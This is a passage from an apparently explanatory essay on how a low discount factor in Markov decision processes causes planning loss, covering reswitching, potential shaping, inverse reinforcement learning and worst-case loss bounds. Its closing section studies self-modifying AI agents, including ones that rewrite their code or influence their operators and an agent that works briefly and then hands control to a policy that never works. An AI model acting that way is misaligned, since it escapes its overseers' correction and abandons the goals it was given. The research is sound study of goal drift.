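| Permanent loss per step d | Blackwell threshold | Agent's choice | Planning loss under Γ |
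|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.94 | steady income | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | bonus | 195 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | bonus | 95 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | bonus | 5 |
| 0.006 | 0.9988 | bonus | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.9998 | bonus | 0 |

As d shrinks, the threshold approaches 1 and the loss disappears. In the last row the threshold is above both γ and Γ, so the evaluator would also take the bonus. An evaluator with a discount factor above the threshold would still object, and for any fixed d above zero the loss, d/(1−Γ) − 5, grows without limit as Γ approaches 1. The size of the loss therefore depends on Γ, which does not enter the threshold.

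Denis proposes a measure of loss that doesn't require choosing Γ. It compares the agent's policy with a Blackwell-optimal one at the threshold, or at γ if γ is higher. Denis states that the measure is positive for every agent whose γ is below the threshold, but the policies tie at the threshold. In Boone's example, both paths are worth 50 at the threshold of 0.98, so the measure is zero for an agent that loses 95 under Γ = 0.999. In Denis's own problem, it is also zero for an agent that starts beside the small reward and stays there.

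Two problems can even have the same threshold and completely different losses. Suppose an agent may accept rewards of 49, −99 and 50 on three successive steps, or decline and receive nothing. Accepting is worth

49 − 99γ + 50γ² = (1−γ)(49 − 50γ),

which is positive below 0.98 and negative above it, as in the bonus example. An agent with γ = 0.95 accepts and expects to gain 0.075. Under Γ = 0.999 it loses 0.00095, about a hundred-thousandth of the 95 lost by taking the bonus. The rewards add up to zero, so only their timing matters, and a patient evaluator hardly cares about timing. The loss is greatest at Γ = 0.99, where it is 0.005.

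## A choice that reverses twice as patience grows

In most of the examples so far, raising the agent's discount factor towards Γ reduces the planning loss or leaves it unchanged. But raising it only part of the way can create a loss where there was none.

In a well-known example from economics, Samuelson's *A Summing Up* (1966) compares two ways of making the same product. Plan A needs 7 units of labor at step 1, while plan B needs 2 at step 0 and 6 at step 2. Each unit costs 1. Both plans deliver the product at step 3, and the agent has to choose one of them.

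| Discount factor | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.80 | 2.96 | A |
| 0.6 | 4.20 | 4.16 | B |
| 0.9 | 6.30 | 6.86 | A |

An evaluator with Γ = 0.9 prefers A. An agent with γ = 0.4 also chooses A, so it has no planning loss. A more patient agent with γ = 0.6 chooses B and has a planning loss of 0.56.

A very impatient agent avoids B because of the 2 units it must pay immediately. A very patient agent avoids B because it takes 8 units of labor in total instead of 7. In between, the agent discounts the last 6 units enough to make B slightly cheaper. The value of A minus the value of B is

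2 − 7γ + 6γ² = (1 − 2γ)(2 − 3γ),

which is negative only when γ is between 1/2 and 2/3. By its own calculation, no agent saves more than 0.042 by choosing B, so the evaluator's loss of 0.56 is at least 13 times the agent's gain.

The loss counts as harm if the default is plan A, for instance because A is already in use. If the default is to make nothing, B does no harm, because all its costs come before the product, as with any investment.

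The two thresholds correspond to discount rates of 100% and 50% per step, which are less extreme than they seem if steps are long. If each step lasts ten years, the rates are about 7.2% and 4.1% per year.

### What Samuelson used the example to show

Cohen and Harcourt (2003), in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, explain the example with champagne. In plan A, 7 units of labor make brandy, which then ferments into champagne. In plan B, 2 units of labor make grape juice, which ripens into wine, and another 6 units of labor spent shaking the wine turn it into champagne. Economists call the return to plan A at low interest rates "reswitching".

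Reswitching became important in a dispute from the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s between economists in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. In simple models with a single good, a lower interest rate goes with more capital and a higher sustainable level of consumption. Samuelson tried in 1962 to extend these results to economies with many kinds of capital goods, but in 1966 he conceded that they "cannot be universally valid".

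In the champagne example, 56 workers can finish 8 units per step using plan A, but only 7 using plan B. If the interest rate falls from just above 100% to just below it, producers switch to B and long-run output drops by an eighth. An agent that starts a new order at every step and plans with γ = 0.6 also chooses B. Under Γ = 0.9, its loss is 0.56 per order, or 5.6 in total.

Samuelson was less sure that reswitching matters in practice. Mises Daily's *The Reswitching Question*, a defense of the Austrian school of economics, quotes him as saying that whether it is rare is "not an easy question to answer". He suspected that a modern economy has so many techniques available that the usual pattern holds. Cohen and Harcourt emphasize a different concession, that reswitching may be normal in theoretical models with more than one good. This is compatible with Samuelson's suspicion, which was about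 real economies.

### Why there can be more than one threshold

By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes, or fewer by an even number. The rewards of A minus those of B are 2, −7 and 6. These change sign twice, so there are either two thresholds or none.

For discount factors below 1, the number of thresholds is also at most the number of times the running total of the differences changes sign, which gives a sharper test. Suppose an agent can accept a bonus of 1, followed by a cost of 3 and then a refund of 1. The rewards change sign twice, but the refund is too small to put the agent ahead again. The running totals are 1, −2 and −1, so there is only one threshold, at 0.38. In Samuelson's example the running totals are 2, −5 and 1, so A falls behind but finishes with the higher total.

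Two changes of sign do not guarantee a double reversal, as Foster and Mitra's $10 million and $12 million projects showed.

There is no general limit on the number of reversals. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, for any even number of chosen discount factors, some MDP has two policies that alternate as the optimal one across the intervals between those values. In their construction, one action pays a fixed reward immediately and the other leads through a chain of states. They set the rewards along the chain so that the two actions have equal value at exactly the chosen discount factors.

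One of their examples has thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. After rescaling, it is equivalent to an offer of rewards of −24, 250, −875, 1,250 and −625 on five successive steps, which the agent may decline for a reward of 0. Agents with γ = 0.3 or 0.7 value the offer at 0.94 and accept it, while agents with γ = 0.1 or 0.5 decline. Under Γ = 0.9 the offer is worth −6.56, so accepting it does harm. As γ grows from 0.1 to 0.9, this harm appears, disappears, reappears and disappears again.

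### A harmful project that needs an investment

That offer is artificial, but an ordinary project can also produce a double reversal if it costs money to start, then earns money, and finally leaves damage behind. The mine described earlier costs 30 to open and pays 5 per step for the next 20 steps. Suppose that its pollution costs 2 per step forever from step 21 onwards, and that the default is to leave the ore alone.

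| Discount factor | Value of opening the mine | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −10.3 | leave the ore |
| 0.9 | 7.3 | open the mine |
| 0.95 | 17.3 | open the mine |
| 0.99 | −101.8 | leave the ore |

Agents with discount factors between about 0.867 and 0.975 open the mine. The opening cost deters less patient agents, and the pollution deters more patient ones. If Γ is 0.99, raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 turns a harmless agent into one that does harm of 102. Raising γ further to 0.95 does not help, since the agent still opens the mine and values it even more highly.

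The running total starts at −30, climbs to 70 by step 20 and falls below zero after step 55. Without the opening cost, it would change sign only once. Every agent with γ below a single threshold would then open the mine, so raising γ partway could not cause the harm.

### Smallwood's regions

In *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*, Smallwood (1966) studied how the best policy in an MDP depends on the discount factor, because decision-makers often do not know that factor precisely. He developed a procedure for finding the discount factor at which two policies tie, and extended it to divide a range of discount factors into regions according to which policy is optimal. Blackwell's proof implies that there are finitely many regions.

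Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, gave a method that covers the entire range of discount factors from 0 to 1. It starts at 0, where the best policy takes the highest immediate reward in every state. It then finds the next discount factor at which a different action in one state would be equally good. To do this, it finds roots of polynomials by repeatedly halving an interval and counting the roots inside. It then changes the action and looks for the next such discount factor. The policy after the last change is Blackwell-optimal. Smallwood's procedure could not identify such a policy, because it worked on a fixed range that ended below 1.

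Hordijk and colleagues apply their method to a problem Ronald Howard published in 1960, about a taxi driver who works in three towns. In their version, the driver can cruise for passengers or wait at a cab stand. The average rewards in the table follow from their data.

| Discount factor | Where the driver waits at a stand | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.14 | nowhere | 9.20 |
| 0.14 to 0.52 | second town | 12.50 |
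| 0.52 to 0.79 | second and third towns | 13.15 |
| above 0.79 | all three towns | 13.34 |

Here the driver's choice in each town changes only once, and every change raises the long-run average. Samuelson's example also divides into regions, but plan A is best in both the first and the third. Dewanto and Gallagher note that Smallwood had already observed separate intervals of the discount factor with the same optimal policy. They connect this to Jiang and colleagues' point that the loss from a low discount factor need not fall steadily as the factor rises. If Γ lies in the later of two such intervals, an agent whose discount factor lies in the earlier one has no planning loss, while an agent whose factor lies between them may have one.

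For a fixed Γ, the planning loss is constant within a region and can jump at its borders. In Samuelson's example with Γ = 0.9, it jumps from 0 to 0.56 at γ = 1/2 and back to 0 at γ = 2/3. The agent's valuation does not jump, because the old and new policies have equal value under γ at the border. Within each region, the value of the best policy is a smooth function of the discount factor, as *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) recalls. The agent therefore cannot detect the jump in loss under Γ from its estimate of its own performance.

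Mapping the regions can take a lot of computation. For Howard's problem of when to replace a car, the method of Hordijk and colleagues needs a table with 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. They expected that a mainframe of the time could handle the computation, but recommended methods that exploit the problem's structure.

The number of regions can be infinite if the agent does not know the transition probabilities and judges each policy by the worst case it considers possible. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that a Blackwell threshold still exists if the possible probabilities for each state and action form a shape with finitely many corners. But *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs a problem without this property in which the better of two actions switches infinitely often as the discount factor approaches 1, so neither is Blackwell-optimal. Both actions have the best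 long-run average, so the difference between them becomes a negligible share of the total for a very patient evaluator.

### Raising the discount factor part of the way

Raising γ partway toward Γ cannot increase the planning loss if, for every pair of policies, the running total of reward differences changes sign at most once. Suppose an agent switches from one policy to a second when its discount factor rises. The first policy was at least as good under the lower factor, and the second is at least as good under the higher one. The single threshold where their ranking reverses must lie between the two factors or at one of them, so the second policy is also at least as good under any larger Γ.

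The condition holds when the only choice is whether to take one early benefit followed only by costs, or whether to sell an asset or keep it. Quah and Strulovici's stopping problems are safe instead because the agent can leave at any time. The mine would be one of these problems if its owner could walk away before the pollution costs began. The owner would then escape those costs, though other people might still bear them.

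Checking whether any policy is optimal in two separate ranges of γ is not enough, because the planning loss can rise with γ even when none is. Suppose Samuelson's agent can also choose a plan C that costs 4.6 immediately. Plan A is now best when γ is below 0.5, B from 0.5 to about 0.658, and C above that. Raising γ from 0.4 to 0.6 switches the agent from A to B. Under the evaluator's Γ = 0.9, C is best, followed by A and then B, so the switch increases the planning loss from 1.70 to 2.26.

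Someone who plans to raise an agent's discount factor should therefore calculate the value of both the old and new policies under Γ. In a known MDP, this only requires solving one set of linear equations for each policy, which is easier than finding the best policy for Γ. If the new policy is worse, the old one is still available.

Raising γ gradually to Γ avoids a lasting loss if the agent acts only in a simulation until the increase is complete. If it acts in the real world before then, it may do something it cannot undo. An agent whose discount factor rises slowly from 0.8 to 0.99 would open the mine soon after the factor passed 0.867. It would regret opening the mine by the time the factor reached 0.99, but the pollution costs would still follow.

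## A loan priced at the agent's own discount rate

The examples so far depended on particular circumstances, such as a delayed penalty or an asset that can wear out. But an agent's impatience can do harm in almost any environment if the rewards contain something like a loan whose interest rate equals the agent's discount rate.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can borrow 0.9 now and pay 0.1 at every later step, forever. The interest rate is 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%, which is also the agent's discount rate. The loan is therefore worth

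0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0,

and the agent doesn't care whether it borrows. Now add a bonus of 0.001 for each later step in debt. The bonus is worth 0.009 to the agent, so it takes the loan.

Under Γ = 0.99, the net payments of 0.099 per step cost 9.8, and the loan is worth −8.9. If the default is not to borrow, the harm and the planning loss are both 8.9, nearly a thousand times what the agent expects to gain. An agent with a discount factor of 0.901 would refuse the loan.

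The agent has in effect sold a permanent income for barely more than it thinks the income is worth, which was also the most harmful price in the earlier example of selling an asset. A lender may set such a price deliberately, because a lender who knows the agent's discount rate earns most by charging the highest interest the agent will accept.

The harm also occurs when the agent can repay the debt. Suppose that at any step it may pay 1 to end the loan, instead of paying 0.1. The agent calculates that staying in debt costs 0.99, which is less than 1, so it never repays. Under the evaluator's larger discount factor that cost is 9.9, so the evaluator would repay at once.

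With repayment allowed, the loan also shows that the earlier bound of (1−γ)H on the loss in gain cannot be improved. H is the span of the best long-run policy's bias. Here it equals the cost of getting out of debt, which is 1, so the bound is 0.1 per step. The agent loses 0.099 per step, and a smaller bonus would bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0.1.

### Potential shaping under two discount factors

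The loan is a case of potential shaping, a way of changing rewards without changing which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it as a way to help programs learn by giving them extra rewards during training. One assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. In the loan, Φ is 1 in debt and 0 otherwise. Borrowing then adds 0.9, staying in debt adds 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and repaying adds −1.

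*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a short proof that every policy that was optimal under γ remains optimal. Each state s_t after the first contributes to the discounted total twice. Arriving there adds γ^(t−1) × γΦ(s_t), and the next move subtracts γ^t Φ(s_t). These amounts cancel, so if Φ is bounded, the total changes only by −Φ(s_0). This change is the same for every policy because all policies start in the same state. The paper compares this to the energy needed to move an object against gravity, which depends on where the object starts and ends but not on its route.

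Under Γ, the two amounts are Γ^(t−1) × γΦ(s_t) and Γ^t Φ(s_t), which no longer cancel. The total change is

−Φ(s_0) − (Γ−γ) [ Φ(s_1) + ΓΦ(s_2) + Γ²Φ(s_3) + … ].

Apart from the fixed first term, the evaluator in effect subtracts (Γ−γ)Φ for every state the agent visits after the first. In the loan example, this is 0.09 per step in debt, or 9 over the evaluator's effective horizon of 100 steps. The bonus reduces the loss to 8.9.

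A negative potential makes the agent a lender that gives up reward now for income later. The agent is again indifferent, but the evaluator gains. Even a tiny penalty then makes the agent refuse a good investment, which causes a planning loss but no harm if the default is not to lend.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition to the rewards can make the agent choose a worse policy, unless one knows something about the environment. An addition that is safe in every environment under both γ and Γ must therefore be a shaping term for both factors, which is true only of additions that give the same amount at every step.

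Shaping rewards are harmless as a training aid if the evaluator counts only the original rewards. The agent then follows a policy that is optimal for those rewards under γ, as it would without the shaping. The extra disagreement arises only when the evaluator also counts the added rewards, as it would if the agent had really borrowed money.

### A reward function for almost any disagreement

Potential shaping can turn nearly any pair of policies into an example of harm. Suppose policies π₁ and π₂ start in the same state. Let w₁(s) be the expected number of visits π₁ makes to state s after the start, with a visit at step t weighted by Γ^(t−1), and define w₂(s) the same way for π₂. If w₁ and w₂ differ in at least one state, some reward function makes π₁ optimal under γ but worse than π₂ under Γ.

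To prove this, begin with any reward function for which π₁ is optimal under γ. One that pays 1 for each action π₁ would take and 0 for any other action will do. Then add potential shaping with

Φ(s) = λ (w₁(s) − w₂(s)),

where λ is a positive number. This is a loan for visiting the states that π₁ visits more often than π₂. The policy π₁ stays optimal under γ whatever λ is. Under Γ, its lead over π₂ changes by

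−λ (Γ−γ) Σ (w₁(s) − w₂(s))²,

where the sum runs over all states. The sum is positive because the weights differ somewhere, so a large enough λ makes π₁ worse than π₂. If π₂ is the default policy, π₁ does harm.

A large λ may require large rewards. If rewards have to stay within fixed limits, one can divide the whole reward function by a large number without changing any choice. The original rewards, which make the agent prefer π₁, then become very small, while the loan can remain as large as the limits allow. In the loan example, the bonus of 0.001 is the small original reward. An agent that plans exactly will act on even the smallest difference in value, but one that makes errors larger than 0.009 might turn the loan down.

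Suitable pairs of policies exist whenever, in at least one state, the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state. For example, two policies can start in that state, take actions there with different next-state probabilities, and act identically everywhere else. If both policies gave every state the same weight, moves out of the other states would contribute equally to the weights under both policies, but moves out of the starting state would not. The weights would then differ in some state, which contradicts the assumption that they were the same.

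If actions never affect the next state, the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal under every discount factor. In every other environment, some reward function makes the optimal policies under γ and Γ differ.

### Learning rewards from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. This requires a model of how the agent chooses actions, including the agent's discount factor.

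Skalse and Abate write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animals and to teach machines from demonstrations. It could also help find out what people want, but no realistic model of human choice is free of error. Estimates of people's discount rates, for example, vary widely.

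Potential shaping makes errors in the discount factor dangerous. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or take a detour through a middle state. The detour costs 1 on entering the middle state and nothing afterwards, so the agent goes straight. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 could explain this choice equally well with a cost of 181 on entering the middle state and a reward of 200 on leaving it. The detour is still worth −181 + 0.9 × 200 = −1. But with a factor of 0.91 it is worth +1, so an agent maximizing the inferred rewards would take the detour. The closer the two factors are, the larger the inferred cost and reward must be to reverse the choice, but some amounts always do.

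Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a similar three-state example to explain a general theorem. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Distance | How the two reward functions rank policies |
|---|---|
| 0 | in the same order |
| about 0.5 | in largely unrelated orders |
| 1 | in opposite orders |

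The distance calculation first removes differences that do not affect the ranking, such as potential shaping and the overall scale of the rewards. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If an agent uses the wrong reward function, the share of the attainable range of value that it can lose is at most a constant times the distance.

The theorem concerns a program that infers an agent's rewards while assuming a discount factor different from the agent's. If actions affect the next state in at least one state, no upper bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true rewards, however close the two factors are. This holds whichever discount factor is used to measure the distance.

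The theorem applies to every model in which potential shaping leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. These include the three most common models: agents that always choose an optimal action, "Boltzmann-rational" agents that choose better actions more often, and agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. By contrast, misjudging how randomly the last two kinds of agent behave does not change the inferred ranking of policies.

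The proof compares two reward functions, one in which the agent borrows and one in which it lends on the same terms. If the interest rate equals the agent's discount rate, both loans are worth 0 to the agent, so it behaves the same way in either case. Under any other discount factor, the two reward functions rank the policies in opposite orders, so they are at distance 1. A program given only the agent's behaviour must return the same answer for both, and any answer is at least 0.5 away from at least one of them.

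This ambiguity remains even if the program knows the agent's discount factor exactly, if somebody then uses the inferred rewards with a different one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) had already shown that none of the standard models can guarantee the correct optimal policy after such a change. So a patient evaluator cannot safely infer what an impatient agent wants and then plan for it under Γ. The later theorem shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct rankings, contrary to the 2023 paper's prediction.

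People may not have a constant discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Joining a gym has a reward of −1 now, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit on the step after that is 30. At first, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so someone who does not foresee this change joins and then does not exercise. The paper proves that the behaviour of agents whose preferences change like this is generally not enough to identify the correct optimal policy, even with unlimited data.

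### How typical the worst case is

One could object that these theorems describe the worst case. A single pair of misleading reward functions rules out a guarantee, but a program biased toward simple explanations would not normally infer a cost of 181 and a reward of 200 from somebody avoiding a detour. Skalse and Abate accept that their result may not hold if the program is restricted to a smaller set of reward functions, though that set must still contain the true one.

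Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper gives the example of reward functions that reward only a single move between states. No two of these differ by potential shaping, which rules out hidden loans. Skalse and Abate also say that the discount factor no longer affects which policy is optimal, but this is not true when the outcome of a move depends on chance. Suppose one route has a 50% chance of reaching the reward after one step and otherwise never reaches it, while another is certain to reach it after ten. Agents with a discount factor below 0.926 prefer the gamble, and more patient agents prefer the certain route.

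Experiments also give the reply some support. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

Another approach is to infer the discount factor along with the rewards, but one agent's behaviour is not enough for this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for agents with a preference for unpredictability, any assumed factor can fit. To make it fit, one multiplies the value of each state by the true factor minus the assumed factor and adds the result to that state's reward. This is the same kind of correction as the evaluator's (Γ−γ)Φ, with the state's value as the potential.

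Yao and colleagues therefore study several experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. An example might be doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. Each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns, so fewer combinations of discount factors should fit.

They tested this on a problem with four states and on two small grid worlds, trying discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, only the true combination of factors could reproduce the experts' behaviour. With two experts in the four-state problem, every pair of different factors could, each with its own reward function. In new versions of the task, planning with about 40% of these reward functions lost more than half of the attainable value on average.

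The result for three experts is weaker than it looks, because the search could not find combinations that fall between its steps. In the four-state problem, the experts' discount factors are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, and the three states after the start give rewards of 6, 7 and 10. If the rewards were 6.2, 7.2 and 10.2 instead, experts with factors of about 0.175, 0.377 and 0.829 would behave in the same way. This calculation gives the preference for unpredictability a weight of 1 and assumes the final state gives its reward at every step. Other small changes to the rewards also produce matches.

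In both combinations, the experts are in the same order of patience. The two algorithms developed by Yao and colleagues recovered the correct order in all three problems, but often got the exact discount factors wrong. In the four-state problem, one algorithm estimated the factors as 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98, and planning with its inferred rewards lost 21% of the attainable value in new versions of the task. In the grid worlds, it also got some of the factors wrong, but lost only 4% in one and almost nothing in the other.

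These are small problems, and the method requires experts who all have the same goal. If their goals may also differ, an observer can again explain each expert's behaviour with any discount factor.

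## The largest loss that impatience can cause

The evaluator lost 8.9 from the loan in the previous section, although no two rewards in the problem differed by more than 1. The same evaluator can lose almost ten times as much in other problems with the same range of rewards. To find the limit, suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the evaluator knows nothing else about the problem. The maximum value is then 1/(1−Γ), or 100 when Γ = 0.99.

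### A simple bound

Raising the discount factor from γ to Γ adds Γᵗ − γᵗ to the weight of the reward at step t. Since no reward is below 0 or above 1, the value of any policy rises by at least 0 and at most

Δ = 1/(1−Γ) − 1/(1−γ) = (Γ−γ)/((1−Γ)(1−γ)).

Jiang and colleagues use this fact to limit the planning loss. Let π be the agent's policy and π* the best policy for Γ. From any starting state,

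V_Γ(π*) ≤ V_γ(π*) + Δ ≤ V_γ(π) + Δ ≤ V_Γ(π) + Δ.

The first inequality holds because raising the discount factor from γ to Γ increases a policy's value by at most Δ, the second because π is the best policy under γ, and the third because raising the factor never lowers a policy's value. The planning loss is therefore at most Δ, the difference between the two effective horizons. For γ = 0.9 and Γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 − 10 = 90.

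The agent can lose at most a fraction 1 − m of the maximum value, where m is the agent's effective horizon divided by the evaluator's. In this case m is 0.1, so the loss is at most 90%.

The proof works for any policy in place of π*, including the default, so Δ also limits harm. If the rewards have a different range, the bound is Δ times the gap between the highest and lowest reward, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice. If the agent's policy falls short of the best value under γ by ε, the second inequality needs an extra ε, and the loss is at most Δ + ε. Jiang and colleagues add a term for errors in the agent's model in the same way.

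The loss equals Δ only if the rejected policy earns 1 at every step after the first and the agent's policy earns nothing after the first. The agent would choose its policy only if an immediate reward of 1 were worth at least as much to it as all the later rewards from the rejected policy, which are worth γ/(1−γ). This requires γ to be at most 1/2, so when γ is larger, the largest possible loss is smaller than Δ.

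### The exact worst case

Suppose an agent chooses once between two paths. The first pays 1 for k steps and then 0 forever. The second pays 0 for k steps and then 1 forever. To the agent they are worth

(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ) and γᵏ/(1−γ),

so it takes the first path if γᵏ is at most 1/2. The evaluator loses most when k is as small as this condition allows, which is the number of steps in which the agent's weight on a reward falls by half. That number is −1/lg γ, where lg is the logarithm to base 2.

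Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The first gives a reward of 1 on each of the first k steps and nothing afterwards. The second gives nothing for k steps and then a reward of 1 on every step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the weight on future rewards halves every 6.6 steps, so 7 is the smallest whole number k for which the agent prefers the first path. At k = 7, it values the first path at 5.22 and the second at 4.78, and takes the first. Under the larger discount factor Γ = 0.99, the first path is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2, so this choice loses 86.4.

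The loss can be slightly larger, because the agent is not quite indifferent between these paths. If the seventh reward on the first path is 0.183 instead of 1, both paths are worth 4.78 to the agent, and any tiny bonus on the first path will make the agent choose it. The evaluator then loses 87.2. By choosing the first path over the second, the agent in effect takes out a loan at its own discount rate, borrowing for seven steps and then repaying 1 per step forever. The loan in the previous section caused a much smaller loss because its repayments were only 0.1 per step.

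Tětek and colleagues proved that no problem with rewards between 0 and 1 is worse than this. As before, let d_t be the expected reward of the agent's policy at step t minus that of the rival. Each d_t lies between −1 and 1. The agent's choice requires

d_0 + γd_1 + γ²d_2 + … ≥ 0,

and the evaluator's loss is −(d_0 + Γd_1 + Γ²d_2 + …).

Suppose d_i is below 1 at some step i and d_j is above −1 at a later step j. One can then lower d_j by a small amount x and raise d_i by γ^(j−i)x. The agent's sum stays the same, but the evaluator's loss grows by

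Γⁱ(Γ^(j−i) − γ^(j−i))x,

which is positive. In the worst case, then, no such pair of steps exists. The differences are 1 up to some step and −1 after it, with at most one value in between. The agent must also be exactly indifferent, since otherwise one could lower some d_t and increase the loss further. These conditions leave only one possible sequence.

With k equal to −1/lg γ rounded up to a whole number, the resulting bound is

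planning loss ≤ (Γᵏ + Γᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(1−Γ) − (Γ/γ)ᵏ⁻¹ (γᵏ + γᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(1−γ).

If γ is at most 1/2, k is 1 and the formula reduces to Δ. If γ is close to 1, the rounding hardly matters. By the time the agent's weight has fallen to 1/2, the evaluator's has fallen only to about 2^(−m), because Γ is approximately γᵐ. The largest loss, as a share of the maximum, is therefore about

2 × 2^(−m) − 1 = 2^(1−m) − 1.

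Tětek and colleagues write the same approximation in the form 2Γ^(−1/lg γ) − 1. Some copies of their paper omit the minus sign in the exponent, which would give a loss of 114 out of 100 in the example.

| Agent's γ | Evaluator's Γ | Ratio of horizons m | Maximum value | Exact worst case | Simple bound Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 87.2 | 90 |
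| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 100 | 41.7 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 973 | 980 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 867 | 900 |

The simple bound is good enough for most purposes. For γ near 1, it exceeds the exact worst case by at most about 9% of the maximum value. The relative difference is greatest when the two discount factors are close together, where the exact worst case is about 69% of Δ.

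The simple bound is also safer for an agent that makes mistakes. If the seventh reward on the first path falls from 0.183 to 0.083, choosing that path becomes an error that loses the agent 0.053 under its own discount factor but adds 0.094 to the evaluator's loss. Tětek and colleagues add the agent's planning error to the exact bound, but that total is slightly too low here. Adding the error to Δ instead always gives a high enough total.

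### What the bounds can guarantee

Without knowing more about the problem, a useful guarantee requires an agent almost as patient as the evaluator. To rule out a loss of more than 10% of the maximum, the agent's effective horizon must be at least 86% of the evaluator's, or 90% by the simple bound. If γ stays fixed while Γ approaches 1, m approaches 0 and the worst-case loss approaches the maximum.

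Even this guarantee fails if the evaluator measures the loss as a share of the best value attainable in the problem. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can either take a reward of 0.06 now or receive 1 at every step from step 50 onwards. It values the later rewards at 0.05, so it takes the 0.06. Under Γ = 0.99 the later rewards are worth 60.5, so the agent loses 99.9% of the best attainable value. This loss is smaller than 87.2, but it is a larger share of the best attainable value. With a longer delay and a smaller immediate reward, the share can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

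### One choice with no way back

A single bad decision is enough to cause the worst case. The agent collects rewards for a few steps and then earns nothing forever, because it cannot change paths.

The loss would disappear if the agent could switch paths. Suppose that after the seven rewards of 1 the agent may move to the start of the other path, where it receives 0 for seven steps and 1 from then on. It moves at once, since it would otherwise receive nothing. Its lead in total reward over an agent that took the other path from the beginning rises to 7 and then falls back to 0. The lead is never negative, so the agent's policy is at least as good under every discount factor. The earlier bounds based on the span H are therefore often much lower than the ones here when an agent can always return to the best states.

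The exact number of steps matters less. With the two original paths, every k from 7 to 68 causes a loss, which is 64 at k = 20 and 48 at k = 30. At k = 6 there is no loss because the agent takes the second path, and from k = 69 on there is none because the evaluator also prefers the first path.

Irreversible problems can still cause losses far below the worst case. When an agent with γ = 0.95 depleted an asset through heavy use, an evaluator with Γ = 0.999 lost 452, less than half of the 973 in the table. The careful action in that example gave a reward of only 0.5 per step, so the loss could not exceed 500.

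### Agents that can modify themselves

Tětek and colleagues derived the exact bound while studying whether an AI agent that can modify itself drifts from its original goals. Such an agent might rewrite its own code, or change itself indirectly by exploiting bugs or influencing its operators. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent agents would try to preserve their goals, because a future version with the same goals is more likely to achieve them.

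Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They found that being able to self-modify does no harm if the agent is perfectly rational, foresees the effects of each modification and judges those effects by its current goals. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect.

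In their model, the agent chooses at every step an action and the policy that will choose its next action. They measure the loss afresh at each later step, as the difference between what the agent could still earn from that point and what it will earn. They do not discount this loss for the steps already passed.

For an agent whose only flaw is impatience, the bound on the loss is the same at every step. Suppose the agent planned to switch after t steps to a policy whose value under γ was δ below the best possible. This would lower the plan's value at the start by γᵗδ. An agent that optimizes perfectly under γ accepts no such loss, however small, so its later policies are also optimal under γ, except possibly after events with zero probability. An agent with γ = 0.9 may still lose 87.2 out of 100 from any point onwards, but being able to modify itself does not raise that figure.

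The same argument shows why small optimization errors differ from impatience. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start will accept a loss of δ after t steps as long as γᵗδ is at most ε. The largest loss it will accept is therefore ε/γᵗ, which grows exponentially with t until it reaches the maximum possible loss.

Tětek and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can earn 1 or 0 at every step. Suppose it earns 1 only when it works. With γ = 0.9, it could work for 66 steps and then hand control to a policy that never works again, because at the first step it values all the reward it would lose at less than 0.01. An evaluator with Γ = 0.99 values the same loss, also from the first step, at 51.5. An agent with γ = 0.9 that optimized perfectly would lose nothing in this problem, since working is best at every step under any discount factor.

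The next table applies their formulas to small flaws in an agent that should use a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the maximum value 100.

| Flaw | Upper bound on the loss at the start | Upper bound after 917 steps of self-modification |
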